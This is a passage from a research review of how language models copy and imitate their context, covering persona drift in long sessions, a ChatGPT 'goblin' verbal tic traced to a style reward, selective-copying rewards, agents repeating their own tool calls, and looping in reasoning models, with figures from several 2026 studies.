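| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations. The gap averaged 0.44 and was at least 0.30 in 17 of the models. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted its size. Ding and colleagues call the result for Opus 4.1 an important open question, but that model scored only 0.88 after filler. It was already claiming preferences without the session and had less of the persona to lose. When GPT-5 was used as a second grader, it gave exactly the same grade as Sonnet to 61% of a sample of answers, and the average gap was similar (0.27 with GPT-5, 0.32 with Sonnet). The panel has no OpenAI model newer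 than GPT-5.

The sessions affected the format of answers as well as the models' preference for a language, which is harmless. When told to output one shell command with no introduction, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a session than after filler.

### Imitation or weakened instructions

If the opening instruction loses influence only because more text follows it, any two texts of the same length should reduce the model's compliance equally. If the model is imitating recent text, the reduction should depend on that text's style, and the answers should move towards it. A good experiment to distinguish these explanations would place the same instruction before texts that vary independently in length and style.

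In *ContextEcho*, the filler and the session are equally long, so distance alone can't explain the gap between them. The timing is also evidence against slow fading, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single turn and Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from 0.04 at turn 5 to 0.68 at turn 25. Something in the session's content must cause the gap, but it need not be imitation. In one answer, Sonnet 4.5 chose Python because it suited the project under discussion, which is a sensible use of the context. Rewriting the agent's turns in another style while keeping the facts would show how much of the gap comes from style. *ContextEcho* can't test whether an instruction in the prompt weakens, because the persona comes from training.

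Ding and colleagues restored the persona almost completely with a reminder of about 80 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, the grade rose to 3.00 with the reminder in a recent user message and to 2.57 with similar content in the system prompt. They suggest that recent exchanges influence the model more than the system prompt does. However, the reminder included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the grader was set up to reward, so its success is weak evidence about what caused the drift.

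As the conversations between two bots grew longer, the instruction was further back and there was more text to imitate, so either could explain the change in style. The bot's adoption of its partner's instruction points to imitation, because fading would explain only why it stopped following its own. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no instruction, and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't cause the drift. But imitation could still have played a part, because a bot told to answer in French, for example, would probably still be reading English messages. The bot's own lapses may add to the drift, because models also imitate their earlier responses, according to *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026).

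In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) removed imitation from the comparison by putting the same human-written text after two different prompts and measuring how far apart the model's internal vectors were at each point in that text. Because the text was identical, any difference came from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. With α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference. A prompt's influence can therefore weaken without any imitation, at least in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The difference between vectors doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions. When Xiang increased attention to an instruction to counter drift, the model followed it better but also started copying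 its wording.

The opposite test keeps the conversation and removes the instruction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a software fault that did this by removing an agent's system prompt. After an ordinary greeting, the agent denied that it could communicate with the user through Discord, a chat service. In that case, the earlier messages alone weren't enough to maintain the agent's role.

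### The goblins in ChatGPT

A model can also keep using a word because of its training, without an earlier mention in the conversation to copy. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT, mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", a personality setting users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

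The setting added a system prompt to every conversation, so that concentration might be an effect of context, but the passages of the prompt that OpenAI published ask for playful language and don't mention goblins. OpenAI then compared outputs produced during training for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". As mentions increased under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Some of the model's outputs, including ones that mentioned the creatures, also went into later training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, which would be the most direct test of the reward's effect.

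To tell a habit from copying, one can start many new conversations on unrelated subjects and check that the word is nowhere in the context, including the system prompt, saved memories and retrieved documents. Copying can't produce the first "goblin" in such a conversation, so an unusually high rate of first mentions must come from the weights. To test for copying, as in the honey example, one can replace the first "goblin" in an existing conversation with another word and rescore the later mentions. Deleting the whole Nerdy prompt would be a bad test of copying, because the prompt can trigger the habit without containing the word.

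Habit and copying can operate together. Suppose a habit puts "goblin" into 1% of conversations, and copying then raises the average number of mentions in those conversations from one to four. Total mentions quadruple although the habit is no stronger. The share of conversations with at least one mention is therefore a better measure of a habit than the number of mentions. OpenAI's 66.7% figure refers to the number of mentions.

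OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's source code. OpenAI had identified all six creatures as verbal tics, and Rana's results suggest that naming a word is worthwhile when a model is prone to use it. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the instruction works, but it published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, so the net effect could be measured by running the same tasks with and without them.

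## Measurements of copying from long documents and from an agent's own past steps

Long contexts contain a lot that a model can copy, including the user's documents and the record of an AI agent's past steps. Some of this copying is necessary, because a model needs to copy the right figures from a report and an agent often has to repeat a step.

### Counting copied passages

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured copying by reasoning models, which write out a long working, or trace, before they answer. An n-gram is a string of n consecutive tokens, and n-gram overlap is the share of n-grams in the trace that also occur somewhere in the prompt:

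Overlapₙ(y, x) = (number of n-grams in y that occur in x) / (m − n + 1)

Here x is the prompt, y is the trace and m is the trace's length in tokens. Suppose the prompt is "The red jar holds six plums. The blue jar holds nine." and the trace is "So the blue jar holds nine plums". If we treat each word as a token and ignore punctuation and capitals, the trace has seven tokens and therefore five 3-grams. Three of them ("the blue jar", "blue jar holds" and "jar holds nine") occur in the prompt, so the overlap is 60%. The false statement "The blue jar holds six plums" would score 100%, because all of its 3-grams occur in the prompt. Fang and colleagues also counted 10-grams, which rarely match unless the model has copied a longer passage.

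The problems came from GSM-Infinite, a benchmark that hides an arithmetic problem among many irrelevant numerical descriptions. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-9B, with prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. All seven copied more as the prompt grew. Claude Opus 4.5 copied least, and its 3-gram overlap rose from 20.0% to 29.7%, while Qwen-3.5-Plus's rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. At 64,000 tokens, more than half of the 10-grams in Qwen3.5-9B's traces matched the prompt, which means that much of the copying was of long passages.

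Part of the increase may come from how overlap is measured. A longer prompt contains more distinct n-grams, so even an unchanged trace would match it more often, especially when a program generates the prompt from templates. Scoring each trace against a different problem's prompt would show how much overlap occurs by chance.

The measure also misses some repetition. A model asked to find the three most common words in a long list wrote one of them repeatedly until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. The output's overlap was 0%, presumably because the list never repeated a single word that way.

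### Copying and wrong answers

Fang and colleagues looked most closely at DeepSeek-V3.2 with 64,000-token prompts. Adding up their counts for problems of different lengths gives these totals:

| 10-gram overlap | Traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Accuracy was no better at the lowest overlap than at 20% to 40%, so moderate copying seems harmless. Above 40%, accuracy fell sharply, and the average trace grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000 at the highest overlaps. But only 121 of the 1,050 traces had that much overlap, so even if copying caused all their extra errors, preventing it would raise overall accuracy only from 56% to about 62%.

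Hard problems might cause both copying and errors. To check this, Fang and colleagues grouped the problems by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution, from 10 to 20. Accuracy fell sharply above 40% overlap in every group, so the number of operations can't explain the pattern. But most groups had only about ten traces above that threshold, and the number of operations is a weak measure of difficulty, since DeepSeek solved 61% of the problems with 10 operations and 47% of those with 20. The check also doesn't account for problems that are hard because their irrelevant descriptions closely resemble the relevant ones.

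The reverse is also possible, since a model that can't find the figures it needs may keep copying as it searches. Most high-overlap traces from the two smaller Qwen3.5 models ran out of tokens, which would make the answer wrong whatever had prolonged the trace. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, since its accuracy fell at higher overlaps but its traces didn't get longer.

### Copying from the right passages

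Because a program writes the GSM-Infinite problems, it also records which parts of each prompt the solution needs. Fang and colleagues used this to separate the key evidence from the distractors, meaning everything else, and defined a grounding ratio:

r = Overlap₁₀(y, key evidence) / Overlap₁₀(y, distractors)

If 12% of a trace's 10-grams occur in the key evidence and 6% occur in the distractors, the ratio r is 2. DeepSeek's correct traces typically had higher ratios than its incorrect ones, with more text from the key evidence and less from the distractors. The median ratio was also higher for correct answers in five of the six other models. The exception was again Claude Opus 4.5, whose ratios were less informative because it copied so little (94% of its traces had an overlap below 20%).

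This is the most useful finding in the study, because total overlap doesn't distinguish a model that copies the figures it needs from one that copies the whole document. Copying relevant evidence was associated with correct answers, so the problem is indiscriminate copying. But the ratio only correlates with success, since a model that has already worked out which sentences matter will naturally copy them.

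### A reward for selective copying

Fang and colleagues then trained models to copy more selectively. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each problem, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Their reward, GEAR, is:

R = A + α · Overlap₃(y, key evidence) − β · Overlap₃(y, distractors)

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, α is 0.1, and β is 0.3. The penalty excludes 3-grams that also occur in the key evidence. A correct answer gets at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so copying the evidence can't make up for a wrong answer.

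The reward requires training documents in which the evidence is known. For ordinary web documents, Fang and colleagues chose one to three passages, had a language model write a question about them, and treated the rest of the document as distractors. They kept a question only if the model could answer it again from the chosen passages alone. This check shows that the passages are enough to answer the question, but not that the rest of the document is irrelevant, so the penalty may sometimes discourage useful copying.

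The table gives average scores on five other benchmarks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Before training | Reward for accuracy only | Accuracy and key evidence | Full GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

GEAR scored 2.1 to 4.6 points higher than the accuracy reward, although the training prompts had at most 32,000 tokens. When training rewarded overlap with the key evidence without penalising overlap with the rest, which a model can exploit by copying everything, all three models did worse than with the accuracy reward. With the penalty alone, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 72.0 on the shorter contexts, compared with 78.5 for the accuracy reward and 81.3 for GEAR. The penalty discourages irrelevant copying but does not reward using the evidence.

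These results are better evidence of cause than the correlations, because the researchers changed how the models copied. But less copying can't explain most of the improvement over the untrained models. On the retrieval benchmark Ruler, with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, the accuracy reward raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 81.4 to 93.1, while 3-gram overlap hardly changed, from 36.9% to 35.7%. GEAR raised the score further to 96.2 and lowered the overlap to 27.0%. It also shortened the average trace from 2,808 to 2,066 tokens, so a reward for brevity might have achieved some of the same gain, but Fang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

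### Agents that imitate their own replies

In each round of an agent's work, the model writes an action, and software carries it out and adds both the action and its result to the context. After fifty rounds, the context contains fifty examples of the agent's own behaviour, which the model may imitate as it would the worked examples in a prompt. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues call this tendency conversational inertia.

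When a model wrote a token in a reply, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies (near the tenth token when writing the tenth, for example). This "diagonal attention", measured within five tokens of the matching position and averaged over all heads in the last layer, made up about 2.1% of attention in Qwen3-8B and 1.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention to earlier replies grew with the length of the history, while attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable.

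A fixed reply format would also produce diagonal attention. If every reply has the same layout, an induction head will often find its match at about the same position. Wan and colleagues say that they haven't established that diagonal attention causes poor performance.

They compared four ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks, online shopping and puzzle games. The first keeps the full history up to a generous limit, and the second keeps a sliding window of the last six rounds. The third, clipping, lets the history grow to 12 rounds and then deletes all but the latest one. The last also cuts the history this way but adds a summary of what it deletes. These are the average scores:

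| Model | Full history | Six-round window | Clipping | Clipping with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The two open models scored about 10 points lower with the full history than with the window, while GPT-4o-mini scored only 1.4 points lower. GPT-4o-mini's gap comes entirely from the maze, where it scored 62.0 with the full history and 82.0 with the window. Across the other seven environments, it averaged slightly higher with the full history (65.0 against 63.7), and it gained the most in household tasks and shopping.

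A shorter history contains less to imitate but is also easier to process, so these scores can't separate the two effects. A second maze experiment kept length constant. The agent always started from the same position, but its history contained either four efficient moves towards that position or four wasted ones (right, left, right, left). The agent did much worse with the wasteful history, even when the six-round window soon dropped the original four moves. By then the agent had apparently made more wasted moves, so the window still contained the pattern. With the wasteful start, the agent scored 3.1 using the window and 32.8 using clipping.

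Other results fit the explanation less well. Qwen3-8B repeated its previous action 28% of the time in a crafting game and Llama-3.1-8B only 6%, which suggests that Qwen had more inertia. Yet switching from the window to the full history lowered Qwen's performance in that game by 3.8 points and Llama's by 19.1. Repeating an action also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a long corridor in a maze requires many identical moves.

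### Preference training and clipping

Wan and colleagues developed two remedies, clipping and a training method called context preference learning. For the latter, the model chooses an action twice from the same state, once with its full history and once with only the recent part. Training treats the action from the short history as the better one and minimises a standard loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(a⁺|x) / π₀(a⁺|x)) − log (π(a⁻|x) / π₀(a⁻|x)) ] )

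Here a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other one, x is the short history, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of a⁺ relative to a⁻. Nobody has to judge which action is better, so the preferred action may sometimes be the worse of the two.

The training used 1,000 pairs from each environment and changed 0.4% of the model's parameters. It raised Qwen3-8B's average from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping. Llama-3.1-8B hardly benefited, going from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history and from 59.2 to 59.8 with clipping. The pairs came from the same environments as the tests, so familiarity with those environments may explain part of Qwen's improvement. Diagonal attention in Qwen fell by about 11%.

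Clipping needs no training and takes less computation than a sliding window. A model can reuse its stored calculations only while the beginning of the context stays the same, and a sliding window changes the beginning at every step by dropping the oldest round. Clipping works best in these environments when it removes most of the rounds. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.9 when one of 12 rounds remained, 62.1 when six remained and 60.7 when 11 remained.

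In a web research test of 128 difficult questions that each required many searches, a specialised research model scored 29.3% when clipping kept six of 12 rounds and 25.0% when it kept none. With sliding windows of six to 12 rounds, it scored between 23.4% and 25.0%. Losing the record of earlier searches does more harm when an agent has to combine their findings.

### When the record prevents repetition

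Deleting an agent's history can also make it repeat itself. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and returns exactly the same result. In one example, an agent counting groups of servers searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

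On CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks for agents with tools, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop when the model had its full history. The share rose to 57.3% when software replaced older rounds with a summary each time the history exceeded 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% with a 2,048-token limit.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and deleted the latest completed call and its result from one copy of each. Qwen3-8B made the same call again in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Contextual entrainment would predict the opposite, since the call's tokens were in the context only when the record was present. The information in the record evidently mattered far more than any boost to the probability of its tokens. The exact wording made little difference. At 150 points where the agent had previously looped, it repeated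 the call 15.3% of the time with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the action and its result, and 43.3% with neither.

However, agents can repeat a step even when the context still contains a record of it. Under summarisation, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. When summaries explicitly listed past actions, 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still had loops.

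The apparent conflict with Wan and colleagues probably comes from differences between the tasks. In a maze or a sliding-block puzzle, the latest observation shows the agent's current position or the whole board, so the agent can do without most of its history. Counting servers requires remembering earlier steps. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of clipping that kept six of 12 rounds. It produced loops in 37.0% of runs, more than the full history but fewer than summarisation. Task success was 28.3%, compared with 31.7% for the full history, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 tasks. This was a mild test of clipping because the history reached the clipping limit in only 44% of runs.

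Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues examined. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 12% of runs without one. Difficult tasks may cause both loops and failures, and longer runs have more chances to loop.

Their training method gives better evidence of how much the loops matter. It uses the same loss as context preference learning, but a⁻ is a looping call and a⁺ is the first later action in the same run that breaks the loop.

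| Model | Runs with a loop, before → after | Successful runs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

Removing most of the loops helped the two larger models but hardly changed the smallest model's success. The smallest model may have learned to give up too soon. Its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, and at points where the original model had looped, the share of actions that ended the task rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Dupty and Guo (2026) also report fewer loops in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, where they use a related signal in reinforcement learning, penalising any action whose result duplicates an earlier result.

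### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's history can lower the quality of its work even if the agent never repeats an action. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum.

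The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones to control what fraction were wrong. They then scored whether the model updated the previous sum correctly, even if that sum was itself wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced it.

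Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this experiment establishes cause more firmly than the comparisons of successful and failed runs. The model seems to continue the pattern of unreliable answers rather than copy a particular string, since the correct sum changes each turn. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that the model stays accurate on a counter that only goes up by one each turn, where it fails on the running sum.

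*Pigeonholing* (2026) tests newer models by comparing how often a model solves a problem with and without wrong answers earlier in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two success rates across problems was 0.30 after two wrong answers and practically zero after ten. After two wrong answers, it was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), though on a different set of problems. The paper concludes that even an initially confident model can be led into mistakes. The correlations support this only weakly, because they don't measure how far accuracy fell, and a correlation near zero could mean that the model then failed almost every problem.

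### Developers' observations

Developers have noticed similar behaviour in much longer sessions than most of these experiments cover. In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue* on a livestream. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though it still finished the game. This evidence is anecdotal, with no count of repeats or comparison with a shorter history.

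Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes the problem in Manus, a commercial agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. When reviewing a batch of 20 resumes, Manus often took similar actions for each one because its context was full of such actions. Its developers responded by slightly varying the wording, order and format of the records. Ji gives no figures for the effect. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, rewording a record barely changed how often Qwen3-8B repeated a call, but those tests looked at exact repeats, whereas Manus's problem was treating different resumes alike.

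Ji also advises leaving failed actions in the context to show the model what didn't work. The deletion experiment supports this advice, while the running-sum experiment seems to count against it. The results may differ because a failed action usually comes with an error message, while nothing in the running-sum history marked the wrong answers as wrong.

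## Measurements of loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model can repeat the same passage until it runs out of tokens, even though its whole trace stays in its context. An agent, by contrast, may repeat a tool call because its context no longer contains the first one. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured how often nine open reasoning models loop, and they attribute the loops mainly to what the models fail to learn in training.

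### Loops in competition mathematics

The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens occurred in it at least 20 times. The table gives the rates under greedy decoding, along with those for a stricter threshold of 60 occurrences:

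| Model | At least 20 occurrences | At least 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Reinforcement learning made little difference, but the only evidence is a comparison of Phi-4-reasoning with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which is the same model after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

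The OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, trained on its traces. Pipis and colleagues argue that a student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The gap between 30% and 4% must therefore come from errors in what the student learned. The smaller student has only about a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether its size or its training caused those errors.

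Most models looped more on harder problems. At temperature 0.8, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on its 20 hardest problems and 13% of the time on its 20 easiest. This comparison doesn't control for trace length, and harder problems probably produce longer traces, which leave more room for a loop. The Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept writing sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", like the Qwen3.5 model that kept announcing its final answer.

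### A hard step next to an easy one

To study how learning errors could produce loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers, mostly with 85 million parameters, on a puzzle for which the ideal probabilities are known. The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph in which a start node leads to a central node, the root, and five branches lead from the root to different end nodes. The prompt lists the connections and names one end node as the goal.

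The training text consists of walks from the start to the goal. At every node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3, rather as a reasoning trace sometimes starts over. Only the choice at the root is hard, because every other node has a single way forward. Bachmann and Nagarajan had already found that transformers fail to learn this choice in a simpler version of the puzzle. A loop then arises as follows:

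1. At the start, the model gives the root a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding goes there.
2. At the root, a perfect learner would give the right branch 0.7 and the jump back 0.3. A model that can't tell the branches apart gives each of them 0.7/5 = 0.14, since each is right in a fifth of the training examples. The jump back doesn't depend on the goal, so it keeps its 0.3.
3. The jump back is now the most probable move. Greedy decoding returns to the start, and the same choices follow again.

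Greedy decoding would leave the root if there were only two branches, each with a probability of 0.35, but it would loop with three, each with a probability of 0.23. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but any learner that spreads its probability over options it can't distinguish would do the same, even with no attitude to risk.

The trained transformer behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding it often alternated between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, whereas picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. When the branches were shorter, which makes the right choice easier to learn, a 12-layer model stopped looping and almost always succeeded. Smaller networks looped even on the short branches. A two-layer model jumped from the root to the start about 10 times per test, and a one-layer model about 53 times.

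### Small errors that recur

The second mechanism can cause loops without a hard choice. In another version of the puzzle, the training walk picks a branch at random each time it reaches the root, follows it to the end, and goes back to the start if it hasn't found the goal. The ideal probability is 0.2 for each of the five branches, but a trained model will be slightly off. Suppose it gives them 0.23, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.17. If these errors changed at random between visits, greedy decoding would try different branches and soon find the goal. But if the first branch stays ahead, greedy decoding takes it every time and never finds a goal on another branch.

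The errors tended to persist. From one visit to the next, the top-ranked option stayed the same 80% of the time and the second-ranked one 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option, so the model's tendency to copy its own earlier choices can't explain why that option kept its rank. The model found the goal in 44% of tests, and its most-visited branch had about 12 visits per test. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks to favour untried branches, the loops disappeared and the model always found the goal.

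Copying still makes loops harder to leave. In two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 as the loop went on, the same self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by making one in a thousand training examples an endless walk between start and root. The probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 during a loop, whereas it stayed roughly constant without those examples. This matches the Bayesian example of prose and templates, in which a rare kind of document was enough to make repetition reinforce itself.

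Pipis and colleagues made an error in training the puzzle models for the first version of their paper. They retrained the models and kept their main conclusions, but puzzle results quoted from the first version are out of date.

### What a higher temperature changes

In the first puzzle, a model that can't distinguish the branches jumps back from the root 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raises this to 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2, and with greedy decoding the model always jumps back. A higher temperature therefore ends the loop sooner, but the model still can't identify the right branch.

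Pipis and colleagues measured how sampling at T = 1 affected walk length and success in a variant whose training walks also try wrong branches. At the root, a perfect learner would take the correct branch half the time, and a model that can't tell the branches apart would take it 14% of the time. The trained model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and only 72% reached the goal within the length limit. In the puzzle with small recurring errors, the model's probabilities were already nearly right, so sampling at T = 1 fixed the problem almost completely (29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner).

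The OpenThinker3 students resemble the first case. At high temperatures most of their loops disappeared, but their answers stayed longer than the teacher's. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers a possible reason, though it measures looping differently. It counts how often a model repeatedly returns to a line of reasoning it has already found to be wrong, whether or not the words are the same. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did this in 83% of its failed answers to AIME 2025 problems under greedy decoding, and still in 48% under nucleus sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 52% and 38%. Randomness seems to remove exact repetition more reliably than it removes circular reasoning.

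### One loop, continued by the teacher

One AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the digits in the even positions. It then left out the last digit and required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It called this a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake about five more times.

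The model left this cycle when a different mistake led it to start listing cases. For a last digit of 2, it found all three sets of three digits that add up to 17. It then repeated "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" until it ran out of tokens, when it should have counted the arrangements and moved on.

Pipis and colleagues cut this trace at two points and had both the student and QwQ-32B continue from each. They sampled 50 continuations per model and temperature, and used GPT-5 to judge which ones got past the obstacle:

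| Trace cut at | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contradiction | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| First contradiction | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Start of the final loop | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Start of the final loop | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

Under greedy decoding, the teacher corrected the first mistake in all five attempts and then solved the problem. This supports the idea that the student lacked something the teacher had learned. But from the second point, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations fell into the student's loop. QwQ-32B loops in only 4% of its own answers to AIME problems, so the repetitive text in its context probably contributed. The teacher may also make its own errors at that step. Replacing the student's failed attempts with a short, correct summary before the teacher continues would help to separate these two possible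 causes.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark that, unlike AIME, was designed to cause loops. It has 700 problems of seven kinds. Three kinds involve long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and four require keeping track of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

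The benchmark distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. These are the rates for five open models at three temperatures. Duan and colleagues also varied the sampling cut-offs slightly between temperatures and always applied a mild repetition penalty.

| Model | Numerical, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | Statement, T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
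|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 45.4% | 36.0% | 2.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 38.1% | 24.3% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 19.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.2% | 24.8% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. At T = 0.6, their rate ranged from 4.3% to 44.9% in the 12 open reasoning models and was at most 2.9% in the eight base and instruction-tuned ones. Higher temperatures nearly eliminated them in some models. Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models and persisted at T = 1. With reasoning on and default settings, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had numerical loops in 4.4% and 5.0% of answers and statement loops in only 0.3%.

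The numerical rates may include correct answers. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop when they fill more than 500 tokens, because they say no problem asks for more than 500 digits. But one of their printed examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The square root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop if the model wrote one digit per token. The statement rates don't have this problem.

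### Repetition of meaning before repetition of words

Duan and colleagues examined how statement loops begin, mainly in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence in a trace and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the cases they show, the trace began to cycle through the same few clusters well before it repeated any text exactly. These clusters typically held doubts and fresh starts, such as "Wait, let me think differently." In the trace about divisibility by 22, the model likewise attempted the same argument several times before repeating one line word for word.

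Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping traces with 50 normal ones. Just before a loop, more sentences than usual began with words such as "But" and "Wait", and later tokens attended more to those words. The researchers conclude that this shift in attention drives statement loops, but their comparison doesn't establish that, because a model that can't make progress would also write "Wait" more often.

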